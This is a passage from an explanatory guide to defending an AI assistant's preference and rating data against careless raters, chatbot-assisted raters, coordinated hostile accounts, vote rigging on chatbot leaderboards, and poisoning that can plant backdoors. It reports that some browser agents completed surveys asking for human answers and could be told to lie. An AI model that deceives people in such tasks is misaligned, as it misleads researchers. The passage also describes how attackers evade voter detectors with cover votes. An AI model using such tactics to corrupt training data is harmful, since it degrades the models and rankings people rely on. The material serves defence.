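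Response times can be used to identify raters who couldn't have read the answers. At 250 words a minute, two answers of 150 words take 72 seconds to read, so a vote after five seconds looks suspicious. But a careful rater may need only five seconds if one answer is in the wrong language. A slow vote doesn't prove that the rater was paying attention either, because they may have left the room. The company should look at a rater's typical time over many comparisons and not reject anyone for a single fast vote.

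Agreement between raters is harder to interpret. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. On a single question where opinion is split 70 to 30, two attentive raters disagree 42% of the time. This is also the rate expected by chance, so alpha is about 0 even though neither rater was careless.

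A random clicker would disagree with an attentive rater 50% of the time on that question, which is hard to distinguish from the 42% rate between two attentive raters. On a question where 95% of attentive people agree, the random clicker would still disagree 50% of the time, but two attentive raters would disagree only 9.5% of the time. Agreement is therefore most useful for finding careless raters on questions with an obvious answer. On contested questions, it mostly identifies people with minority views. If the company excluded everyone who disagreed with the majority, A's share would rise to 100%.

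### Estimating raters' errors and the true labels together

The company could work out how reliable each rater was if it knew the true labels, or make a good estimate of the true labels if it knew how reliable the raters were. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating both. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that Dawid and Skene wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of the chance of each answer for each possible true label. It then alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the tables until the estimates stop changing much.

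In a simplified version, which *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls the one-coin model, each rater has a single accuracy. Suppose three paid raters, Ana, Ben and Cleo, judge whether the vitamin doses in ten of the assistant's answers are safe.

| Answers | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
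| 1 to 3 | safe | safe | safe | safe | 98% |
| 4 to 6 | safe | unsafe | safe | safe | 90% |
| 7 to 9 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | 90% |
| 10 | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 38% |

The calculation starts by treating the majority as correct. Ana agrees with it on nine answers out of ten, and Ben and Cleo on seven each, so their estimated accuracies are 90%, 70% and 70%. It then uses these accuracies to judge each answer again, treating "safe" and "unsafe" as equally likely beforehand. If the tenth dose is safe, Ana is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.081. If it is unsafe, the probability is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.049. The chance that it is safe is therefore 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049), or 62%, so Ana's answer is now favored over the majority's.

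To finish the round, the company recalculates the accuracies using these probabilities in place of the majority's verdicts. Ana stays at about 90%, while Ben and Cleo fall to 63%. With these accuracies, the chance that Ana is right about the tenth answer rises to 75%.

Ten answers are far too few for a real decision. The full method also needs more data than the simplified one. With five possible labels, it has to estimate 20 probabilities for each rater. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) lists overfitting, in which a model mistakes chance patterns for real ones, among its drawbacks. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes another assumption, that raters behave the same way throughout. This assumption fails when people get tired after an hour.

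The most important assumption is that raters err independently. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.3 and 0.3 makes sense only if Ben's mistake on an answer doesn't make Cleo more likely to make the same one. Suppose Ben and Cleo are two accounts run by one vitamin seller, who always gives both the same vote. Ana disagrees with them on four of the ten answers and is right every time. Ben and Cleo always form the majority, so the first step gives them an accuracy of 100% and Ana 60%. The second step accepts all their labels as certain, and further rounds change nothing. Three identical accounts among five raters would have the same effect.

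A trusted sample can break this circle. A pharmacist who checked the ten answers would find that Ben and Cleo were right on only six. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used this method to combine the verdicts of two language models, with starting values set from 400 human labels. Later rounds can still move the estimates away from good starting values, so a company that suspects coordination should keep the checked labels fixed throughout.

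### Careless or just different

The Dawid–Skene method also assumes that each item has one true label. This is reasonable when raters judge whether a dose is safe, but not when they judge whether an answer should be long or short. A rater who prefers B when most people prefer A hasn't made a mistake, so the company shouldn't correct the rating.

Published estimates of "noise" in preference data often combine careless ratings with real disagreement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise at 39% in a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences. If random clicking caused all of it, 78% of the raters would have to be clicking at random. Much of the noise is more likely to be disagreement about close or subjective comparisons, and the paper also says that complex or ambiguous questions produce more noise.

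The difference affects how the company should correct for errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Robust DPO, a version of DPO that subtracts the expected effect of flipped labels. For a single vote, the correction amounts to

corrected share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

where ε is the share of flipped labels. If a fifth of raters click at random, ε is 10%, and an observed 66% becomes 70%, as it should. But if the company assumes 20%, it gets 77%, and if it assumes 34%, it gets 100%. The method has then treated everyone who honestly prefers B as an error.

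Wang and colleagues offer another correction and prove that setting the error rate too high does no harm. Their proof assumes that each pair has one answer that everyone would prefer if nobody made mistakes. That assumption suits factual questions. For questions of taste, the company should estimate the error rate from attention checks and repeated pairs, because counting everyone who disagrees with the majority as mistaken would make the estimate far too high.

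Filters that look for suspicious comparisons can't reliably separate bad labels from good ones either. Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random, then trained a model with a method that gives less weight to unstable comparisons. Among the fifth of comparisons with the lowest weights, 30% had flipped labels, so deleting that fifth would have removed more than two good labels for each bad one.

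Judging raters by how they behave across many items is safer. A rater who fails obvious checks and contradicts themselves on easy pairs is probably careless, while one who passes the checks but keeps preferring short answers probably likes short answers. The company should set its exclusion rules before it looks at the votes, then check whether the rules remove one age or language group more than others. Older users may have different tastes, as Petrova and colleagues found, and a filter that removes them would undo the work of recruiting them.

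### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some paid raters now let a language model answer for them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected participants of using AI if they copied a passage from the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. In the standard version of the survey, they suspected 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, even though both groups had approval rates above 98% on their platforms. Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of who had used a chatbot, and the samples were small, but the difference between the platforms is too large to be chance.

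Ordinary attention checks still catch some of these people. About 33% of the suspected chatbot users failed the survey's multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 9% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin found that all three commercial chatbots they tried passed the question, so they think many of the suspected users used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. A minimum completion time would have caught even fewer of them, because they typically took about ten minutes, while the other participants took about six.

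An open question distinguished suspected chatbot users from other people surprisingly well. Asked the shape of a red ball, most people wrote "round" or "circle", while 80% of suspected users wrote "sphere" or "spherical". About 41% of suspected users answered in more than one word, compared with 6% of the rest. This check will stop working once people tell their chatbots to answer briefly.

Stopping participants from using chatbots is difficult. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for participants on Mechanical Turk, at least 27% still seemed to use a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Asking people on Prolific not to use AI reduced suspected use from 8% to zero, but each group had only 50 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

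The request had a clearer effect on browser agents, AI tools that can fill in a whole survey on their own. In tests in February 2026, Google's Gemini agent refused every survey. Anthropic's Claude completed some standard surveys but none of the 30 that asked for human answers, while Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30. Claude and Perplexity nearly always identified themselves as AI when asked. These products change quickly, and a rater could tell an agent to lie.

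Ratings are harder to screen than surveys, because a click leaves no pasted text. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* banned AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged participants who selected and copied text. A rater can evade these checks by photographing the screen, and the checks may also flag a careful rater who copies the name of a medicine to look it up.

Machine-made ratings also break the assumption that raters' errors are independent, even when no one conspires. Xu and Malkin asked survey participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected users, 16 named a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants named a scientist. If raters on the example company's project all ask the same chatbot which answer is better, they will repeat its mistakes, and the Dawid–Skene method will treat them as more accurate because they agree.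 Suppose the chatbot always picks B. If 8% of raters follow it, A's share falls only from 70% to 64%, but if 84% do, it falls to 11%.

The company can look for this by giving several popular chatbots the same comparisons and checking which raters match one of them unusually often. Some people will share a chatbot's taste by coincidence, so a match is a reason to ask those raters to explain a few choices before excluding anyone.

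## Detecting hostile and coordinated accounts

Attention checks rarely catch hostile raters, so the example company has to detect them from what they rate and how. It can judge each rating separately or judge each account by its full history.

A single rating is weak evidence that an account is hostile. If 30% of honest users like answers that recommend a particular vitamin brand, one thumbs-up for such an answer is ordinary. Ten in a row from one account would have a probability of about one in 170,000 if the ratings were independent, but an honest user who likes the brand will approve every time. An account's history can therefore show that its owner is unusual well before there is enough evidence to conclude that the owner is dishonest.

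### Meta's experiment with helpers and trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) compared the two approaches with a test called SafetyMix. They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using labels from invented users, some of whom tried to corrupt it. Each user was assigned about ten messages whose correct labels were already known. Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls, all of one type.

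For all the filters, the researchers split the training data into three parts, trained a model on two of them, and used it to predict the labels in the third. They repeated this until every message had a prediction from a model that had not been trained on it. The example filter removed each message whose label disagreed with the prediction. The account filter counted each user's disagreements and removed everything from users with too many. The combined filter removed the worst accounts, then individual suspect messages from the rest. The researchers then trained a new classifier on what was left. The table shows its error rate on clean test messages, where guessing would give 50%.

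| Type of troll | No filter | Example filter | Account filter | Combined filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls at all | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Flips 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% |
| Flips 80% of labels on hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% |
| Marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% |
| Labels 80% at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
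| Sends only hard unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% |

Against trolls who flipped labels, removing whole accounts did worse than removing single examples, because these trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly and the account filter removed those too. The combined filter did much better. Its error was 12%, fairly close to the 8% the researchers got when they knew exactly who the trolls were and removed every bad example.

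It achieved this by deleting a lot of good data. Against the label-flippers, it removed 83% of the troll examples, but those made up only 54% of what it removed. Filters also delete good data on a service with no trolls, where every filter made the classifier slightly worse (first row of the table).

Ju and colleagues also tried a gentler method that gives each message a score:

score = α × trust in this message + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other messages

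Trust is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label. With α at 0.5, a message with a trust of 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's other messages average 0.9, but 0.4 if they average 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep the message in the first case and remove it in the second. This method reduced the error with label-flipping trolls to 15% and did no harm when there were no trolls. On 527 real messages from conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, it also detected troll-like messages better than scoring each message alone.

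Every filter did worse than no filter at all against what the researchers called gaslight trolls, who sent only unsafe messages and marked them safe. The researchers suggest that part of the reason is that nobody supplied correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the models had little data to contradict the trolls' labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because according to the paper's detection figures, the account filter removed 63% of the gaslight examples and nothing else, yet the error rose from 21% to 38%. A method that keeps every example but blends its label with the model's own prediction during training matched the unfiltered error of 21%.

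Gaslight trolls are the closest match to the example company's attackers, who rate only answers about vitamins, where honest ratings are scarce. In other respects, SafetyMix was harsher than most real services. Each run used only 200 messages from about 20 users, half of them trolls, whereas hostile accounts supply 9.1% of the example assistant's ratings. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the filters rank than of the error rates a company should expect.

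### Later filters

A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues at Meta applied the account filter to real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). They trained a reward model on 94,428 ratings from BlenderBot 3's users, and it classified answers correctly 80.7% of the time without the filter and 82.0% with it. Training on a quarter as many labels from paid crowdworkers raised accuracy to 88.8%, and combining the two sources raised it to 89.2%. Crowdworkers also labelled the test answers, which favours models trained on their labels, but the filter's gain of 1.3 points is still small.

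The study also gives a reason not to exclude people for being rude. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial because a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of their messages. In these conversations, 81% of the answers that users had liked were good, according to crowdworkers, compared with 77% of those that nobody had rated. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. Likes from adversarial conversations were less informative, but many of them seemed genuine.

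*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) had five users label each message. A statistical method similar to Dawid–Skene sorted the messages into two groups based on which users tended to agree, then assumed that the larger group contained the safe messages. In simulations, it recovered the correct labels accurately even when 90% of users were trolls, provided the trolls flipped nearly all their labels. This works because a user who is wrong 95% of the time is as informative as one who is right 95% of the time, once the method can tell them apart. When the trolls labelled at random, the method sometimes did worse than a simple majority vote.

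Ilagan didn't compare this method directly with Meta's filters, and neither follow-up tested gaslight trolls separately. The method also needed about 20 labels from each user, but honest raters of the example assistant leave only one rating a month. The assistant's attackers lie about vitamins but could be truthful about everything else. No single method has clearly replaced the SafetyMix filters. Later work on chatbot rankings compares each person's votes with how honest people usually vote, and large platforms look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

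### Signs that accounts are working together

A sudden rise in ratings on one subject is often the easiest sign to see. The example assistant gets about 100 honest ratings a month on vitamins, or three or four a day. If people rated independently, a day with 12 or more would occur about once in 15 years. But across 100 subjects of the same size, one would have such a day by chance about every two months. A television programme about vitamins could also produce a hundred honest ratings in an evening, so a spike should prompt a closer look at the accounts rather than automatic removal.

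Attackers can avoid a spike by adding ratings slowly. With three extra ratings a day, they would rarely push the daily total to 12, though they would need 11 months to use all 1,000 accounts. Over a longer period, the vitamin topic would still nearly double in size, so the company should compare months as well as days.

Hundreds of coordinated accounts may join in the same week, stay silent for a month and then start rating within minutes of each other. Unrelated people in one country also sleep at the same hours and rate after the same news, so the company should compare accounts with others in the same time zone and on the same subject.

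Near-identical rating patterns don't always indicate coordination. Suppose all 9,990 honest raters judge the same 20 pairs of answers, and opinion on each pair splits 70 to 30. About eight raters will choose the popular answer every time, so their records will be identical by chance. Agreement on unpopular answers is much better evidence of coordination. If one account chooses the unpopular answer in ten of the 20 pairs, the chance that at least one other honest rater has exactly the same record is about one in 600. This calculation assumes that each choice is independent, but people who like short answers will agree on many pairs, so honest matches are more common than it suggests.

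This comparison works only when accounts have rated the same things, as in a panel or a paid labelling project. The assistant's ordinary users each leave a handful of ratings a year on different conversations, so the company has to rely more on what their accounts have in common outside the ratings.

Shared devices and payment details can link accounts that never rate the same answer. Three hundred accounts that pay with one card probably have one owner, but two accounts that do may belong to a couple. Network addresses are weaker evidence, because a university, a library or a mobile phone company can put thousands of people behind one address. Attackers can also rent access to many addresses. All this data is sensitive, so the company should collect only what it needs and keep it out of the training data.

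### Outliers inside the model

The company can also look for ratings that affect the model in unusual ways. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, and texts that it handles in similar ways have similar numbers. The company can run every rated conversation through the model, calculate the average representation for each subject, and inspect the conversations that are unusually far from their subject's average. This may expose a backdoor, because the poisoned examples all contain the same cue, which may shift their numbers in the same direction.

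False ratings are harder to find by examining the text, because the assistant wrote the answer and only the thumbs-up is false. The company can instead calculate how training on each rating would change the model's parameters. Three hundred ratings that promote one brand should push the parameters in similar directions even if the questions differ.

Outliers are defined by comparison with the rest of the data, so looking for them is unreliable when attackers supply most of that data. The hostile accounts can supply 91% of a month's vitamin ratings. If honest ratings sit at 0 on some scale and hostile ones at 1, the average is 0.91, so the honest ratings look like the outliers. The company should measure distance from a trusted sample instead. Even then, a question in a rare language or about a rare disease will be far from the average for innocent reasons.

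Attackers who know how a filter works can adapt by keeping their ratings close to normal ones, spreading them over several subjects, or giving honest ratings most of the time. Each tactic makes the attack less efficient, since an honest rating given as cover does nothing to promote the vitamin brand. A filter that attackers can evade may therefore still slow an attack or make it take more effort. The added effort depends on how much cover the attackers need, which experiments on chatbot rankings have measured.

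### How often a flag is right

Suppose a detector catches 90% of hostile accounts and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. Whether the company can trust the detector's flags depends on how many hostile raters there are. The table assumes the usual 9,990 honest raters.

| Hostile raters | Hostile accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 200 | 82% |
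| 100 | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| 20 | 18 | 200 | 8% |

With 1,000 attackers, the company could remove every flagged account and cut the hostile share of ratings from 9.1% to about 1%. With 20 attackers, doing the same would punish 11 honest people for every attacker caught. But the company can't ignore such a small group, because 20 accounts could tie the vote on five subjects that have only ten ratings each.

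Applying a second, independent check of the same accuracy to the flagged accounts makes the flags much more reliable. About 16 of the 20 attackers remain flagged, along with four honest users, so 80% of the flags are right. But signs of coordination are often not independent. For example, a school class that tries the assistant together shares a network address and submits ratings at the same time. If the second check flags half the honest accounts that the first one flagged, 100 honest users remain flagged and only 14% of the flags are right.

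The company also has to measure both rates. It can estimate the 2% by running the detector on members of its random panel whose identities it has confirmed. The 90% detection rate is harder to measure. The company can simulate attacks and count how many it catches, but real attackers may behave differently, and those it has already caught are by definition the easy ones to catch. If a new kind of attacker lowers the detection rate to 20%, the 1,000 hostile accounts will still supply 7.6% of the ratings after filtering.

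The company's response should also depend on these numbers. When flags are often wrong, it can leave suspect ratings out of the next round of training while it investigates, without closing any accounts.

### Manipulated chatbot rankings

Public chatbot rankings are a good place to test such detectors because a high rank is worth money and researchers can replay past votes with false ones added. Hiding the models' names, as Chatbot Arena does, gives little protection. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study done with the site's developers, trained simple classifiers to detect whether a chosen model had written an answer, based only on which words the answer contained. The classifiers were more than 95% accurate for most models.

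In a simulation based on 1.7 million past votes, moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 false votes. The attacker also had to look at about 206,000 pairs of answers, since the chosen model rarely appeared. The study estimates the attacker's bill as

total cost = number of accounts × price per account + number of actions × price per action + cost of the classifier

If the site has no defences, almost all of the attacker's cost is the classifier, at about $440. The site can require a login, so that accounts cost money, and limit how much each account does. If it allowed 100 actions per account, 206,000 actions would take 2,060 accounts. It can also set puzzles that are hard for bots to solve, or reject questions that somebody has already used. The study estimates that a new question and a new classifier for it cost about $2.20, which would add about $450,000 for 206,000 actions.

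That last figure is probably too high. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to recognise 25 models, and it usually still worked on questions it had never seen. They also found that an attacker can use almost every vote, because the site calculates all its scores together and a false vote between two other models can help the attacker's model by hurting a rival. With 20,000 new votes, this method raised models by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only if the chosen model appeared. *InterPol* (2026) similarly reports that lifting one OpenAI model from fifth place to first took 45,800 interactions, but only 22,200 when the attacker also voted against higher-ranked rivals.

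Chatbot Arena's developers also helped design a test for individual voters. It calculates how likely an honest person would be to cast the same series of votes, and flags the voter if fewer than 1% of simulated honest voters cast votes at least as unlikely. It therefore also flags about 1% of honest voters. The test caught attackers who always supported their own model and voted at random otherwise, but missed those who followed the public ranking whenever their model wasn't involved. To catch these attackers, the site could publish a slightly altered ranking and look for people whose votes match the alterations. Larger alterations would make them easier to detect but make the ranking less useful.

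Min and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could evade the voter test without losing much of the attack's effect. When one of their attacks mixed in about 20% ordinary votes, the detection rate dropped to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. They also tried discarding any vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning. This reduced the gain from their strongest attacks from about ten places to six or seven, but it would also discard every honest vote for the weaker model in those pairs.

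Other manipulations work through sincere votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes supporters who ask questions only in a language or subject where their favourite model does well, then vote for whichever answer is better. A test for dishonest voters would not detect them. Combining this tactic with false votes and with copies of rival models entered to distort the scores raised some models by up to 45 places in a ranking of 55. The example company has the same weakness if it compares two versions of the assistant using whatever questions its most enthusiastic users choose to rate.

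All these rankings come from simulations, but the barriers on the real site were weak in at least one test. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that automated votes got past both of Chatbot Arena's bot checks in October 2024. The votes were all ties, to avoid affecting the results. In early 2025, the site said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. Because detection was this easy to evade, that is only weak evidence that nobody had tried. Close rankings are also fragile even without attackers. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that removing a few votes can reorder the top models on several comparison sites, so a sudden change of leader doesn't show that someone cheated.

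### Reddit's measures against fake votes

The discussion site Reddit deals with fake votes on a far larger scale. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes Reddit as one of the sources chatbots cite most often, so marketers have a reason to plant posts there and upvote them.

Reddit says it revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. It checks for suspicious signs from the moment someone opens an account, and uses language models to look for subtle patterns of coordinated behaviour. It asks accounts that look automated to prove that a human runs them, so wrongly flagged users can clear themselves. It usually acts within five seconds of detecting a problem. Clubic's *Et pourquoi pas ?* reports that human moderators still made more than 52% of the site's removals between July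 and December 2025.

These figures come from Reddit, and they measure how much the system does rather than how accurate it is. Nobody outside the company knows how many fake votes it misses. If 1% of the revoked votes were genuine, the system would be cancelling 20,000 honest votes a day. News reports also disagree about the results. Engadget says that users' exposure to spam fell by 20% from the previous three months, while Social Media Today's *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views* says the fall was from the year before. Social Media Today also says that false positives fell by more than 40%, but Engadget gives that figure for exposure to harmful content. Even if false positives did fall that much, readers would need the starting rate to estimate how many honest users the system still flags.

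### Honest minorities and organised groups

A detector with a low overall error rate can still exclude much of one group. Suppose 300 of the assistant's 9,990 honest raters write in a minority language, and the detector flags 120 of them (40%) because they share unusual questions and tastes. If it flags only 80 of the other 9,690, the company would report a 2% error rate while losing two fifths of its ratings from that language. It should therefore check the exclusions group by group, as with careless raters.

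Nobody can settle these cases by checking whether the ratings are right, because preferences have no true label, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes. An exclusion rule can therefore change the result without anyone being able to tell whether it has improved. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. They argue that inconsistent answers may not be real preferences. That is a good reason to examine those answers closely, but the exclusion rule needs as much scrutiny as the raters because it can change so many verdicts.

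Organised groups are even harder to judge, because coordinated ratings can be correct. Suppose a diabetes charity finds a dangerous mistake in the assistant's advice on insulin and asks its 500 members to give those answers a thumbs-down. The members are right, but their ratings show every sign of coordination, since they cover the same subject on the same evening in the same way, and some come from one conference centre.

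The company should decide separately whether the accounts belong to different people and how much weight their ratings deserve. It can verify accounts, as Reddit does, to settle the first question, and it should tell users in advance whether organised rating is allowed. Even if all 500 members are genuine, they make up only 0.05% of the assistant's users, so their ratings shouldn't decide what everyone sees. The company still shouldn't dismiss their complaint, since a doctor can find the mistake by checking the insulin answers, regardless of the number of votes.

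## Limiting how far a small group can move the model

The example company can train its assistant so that no 500 accounts have much effect on the answers a million users see. It then doesn't need to know whether the 500 accounts that marked down its insulin answers belong to a charity or to a fraudster. Because these defences don't depend on identifying anyone, they also work against attackers no detector has caught. But they also limit the influence of honest people with unusual views, who are a small group too. Most of these methods also make the model slightly worse when nobody is attacking it.

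### Caps on each account

The simplest limit is a cap on how many of an account's ratings count each month. Suppose the 1,000 hostile accounts leave ten ratings each while the 9,990 honest raters leave one. The attackers then supply half of all ratings (10,000 out of 19,990). If the company counts only one rating per account, their share returns to 9.1%. The company can also count every rating but give each account a total weight of one, divided among its ratings. This keeps more of the information from honest people who rate often.

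A per-account cap works only if accounts are harder to get than ratings, so it does nothing against an attacker who opens more accounts. It also doesn't stop attackers from concentrating on one subject, such as vitamins. The company can also cap the total weight that ratings carry within any one subject. The attackers would still dominate the vitamin ratings, but those ratings would be less able to override the pharmacist's checks.

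Caps can help or hurt a minority. They stop a few enthusiasts from outweighing everyone else, but some minorities depend on a few very active members. If 30 speakers of a rare language leave 20 ratings each and the other 9,960 honest raters leave one, those speakers supply 5.7% of honest ratings. With a cap of one rating each, their share falls to 0.3%.

### Medians and the breakdown point

Besides capping how often each user is counted, a company can use a robust average to limit the effect of extreme scores. Suppose seven users score an answer 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 out of ten. The mean is 7.6 and the median, the middle score, is 8. If two hostile users add zeros, the mean falls to 5.9 but the median only to 7. A trimmed mean is a compromise between the two, and dropping the two highest and two lowest of the nine scores would give 7.2.

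The statistician Peter Huber gave this problem its standard form in 1964. In his contamination model, a share 1 − ε of the data comes from the honest distribution and the remaining share ε can come from anywhere:

observed data = (1 − ε) × honest distribution + ε × any other distribution

The breakdown point of an average is the smallest share of bad data that can push it as far as the attacker likes. For the mean of numbers that can be any size, that share is practically zero, because one enormous number is enough. For the median it is 50%. For a mean taken after trimming 10% of the values from each end, it is about 10%.

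Attackers who submit fewer than half of the scores can still shift the median. If a share ε of the scores is hostile and all of those are very high, the median equals the honest score at quantile 0.5 / (1 − ε). With 9.1% hostile scores, the median moves only from the 50th to the 55th percentile of honest scores, but with 40% it moves to the 83rd.

A median's resistance to hostile ratings depends on their share of the ratings it combines. Hostile accounts supply 9.1% of the assistant's ratings overall but can supply 91% of those on vitamins, far beyond the median's breakdown point. The company therefore has to compare the breakdown point with the share of hostile ratings it expects on each subject.

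The median works better for scores on a scale than for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The median of a set of thumbs ratings is the majority's rating, so it is the same whether 51% or 99% of users approve. A small group already has limited influence on the mean of thumbs ratings, since hostile users who make up 9.1% of raters can't move the approval rate by more than 9.1 points. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly a minority disagrees. If 60% of users score an answer 8 and 40% score it 2, the median is 8 and the mean is 5.6.

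Training adjusts many numbers at once, which adds another difficulty. If the company takes a separate median for each of 10,000 parameters and an attacker shifts each median by 0.1, the shifts combine to a distance of 10 (0.1 × √10,000), although each looks negligible alone. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) describes a method that avoids this build-up. It fits all the data, and if the fit is worse than honest data should produce, it removes the points responsible and fits again. When more than half the data are honest, the error in an estimated mean stays within a constant multiple of the honest data's spread, however many numbers there are.

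### A trusted sample when most data are suspect

If half of a dataset is honest and the other half is a copy of it with every score shifted upwards, no average can identify the honest half. Charikar and colleagues show that a company can still produce a short list of estimates, at least one of which is close to the truth. If a share α of the data is honest, the list needs only about 1/α entries in the most favourable cases. The company can then use a small trusted sample to choose from the list.

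For example, suppose users score an answer that recommends the vitamin brand. One hundred honest users give it about 3 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and 1,000 hostile accounts all give it 9. The scores form two clusters, so the list has two entries. The company asks ten members of its random panel, whose average is 3.4. That average has a typical error of 0.6, which is imprecise but easily small enough to rule out 9. The company can then use the average of the 100 honest scores, which has a typical error of only 0.2.

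The attackers could give the answer 4 instead. The ten panel members couldn't reliably tell 4 from 3, so the company might pick the wrong cluster, but it would be wrong by only one point. Charikar and colleagues explain that bad data can't bias the result much if it resembles good data, and that data that would bias it more looks different enough to separate. The number of trusted examples needed to choose among m candidates is proportional to the logarithm of m, so doubling the number of candidates adds only a few examples.

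Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar had already studied paid raters in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016). In their setting, a manager wants to select good items from ratings when most raters may be hostile. They prove that the number of items the manager must check doesn't grow with the number of raters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is 1 / (βε²), where β is the share of items that are good and ε is the share of bad items the manager will tolerate in the selection. If half the items are good and the manager tolerates 10% bad items in the selection, the formula gives 200 checks.

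Each rater has to do much more. The corresponding figure is 1 / (βα³ε⁴), where α is the share of reliable raters. If half are reliable, each rater would have to give 160,000 ratings. That many would be enough, and far fewer might do in practice, but the assistant's users leave about one rating a month. The result is therefore more useful for deciding how much a company should check than how much it should ask of its raters.

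A trusted sample can also set weights. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, assume that data comes in batches from separate sources, such as different websites. For each source, their method looks for the model whose error rate differs most between that source and the trusted sample, and records the size of the gap. It then chooses weights w that add up to one and make this sum as small as possible:

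Σ w × gap + λ × √(Σ w² / number of examples)

The first part favours sources that resemble the trusted sample, and the second favours spreading the weight over plenty of data. A large λ treats all data alike, while a λ near zero puts all the weight on the source closest to the trusted sample. The company can set λ by testing different values on the trusted data.

Konstantinov and Lampert tested their method on reviews of 957 Amazon products. The task was to tell positive reviews of one product from negative ones, using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the others. Their method got 28.9% wrong, compared with 30.1% when using only the trusted reviews and 31.2% when giving all the reviews equal weight. Three methods based on medians got about 33% wrong. The gain is small, and the other products' reviews were less relevant rather than hostile.

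A second experiment was closer to an attack. The researchers divided animal photographs into 60 groups of 500, trusted one group and corrupted some of the others, for example by shuffling the labels. They ran 510 tests, combining 85 labelling tasks with six kinds of corruption. When 50 of the 59 untrusted groups were corrupt, the weighted method clearly beat using the trusted group alone in 442 tests and tied with it in the other 68. When all 59 were corrupt, the two tied in every test. The median methods worked reasonably well until about half the groups were corrupt and then failed. The experiment did not include an attacker who knew the method and adapted to it.

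An account with one rating is too small to be a source, so the example company would have to group accounts, perhaps by the month they joined. The method also depends heavily on whom the trusted sample includes. If 3% of honest raters speak a minority language, a trusted sample of 100 contains about three of them. Ratings from speakers of that language will look unlike the sample, and the method may give them little weight for that reason alone. The company can avoid this by drawing a separate trusted sample for each language.

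### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses a different kind of evidence. Volunteers write notes that correct or explain posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note widely only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, which is known as a bridging rule. In the core of the method, which X has published, each rating is predicted by a sum:

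rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint

The program infers people's viewpoints from who agreed with whom on past notes, without any data on their politics. A penalty discourages high helpfulness scores, so a note gets little credit for praise that shared viewpoints can explain. A note generally needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 to be shown.

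A simplified version for the example assistant would average the approval rates of two camps. Suppose 900 raters are supplement enthusiasts and 100 are sceptics.

| Answer | Enthusiasts who approve | Sceptics who approve | Ordinary average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the brand | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| Suggests seeing a doctor | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

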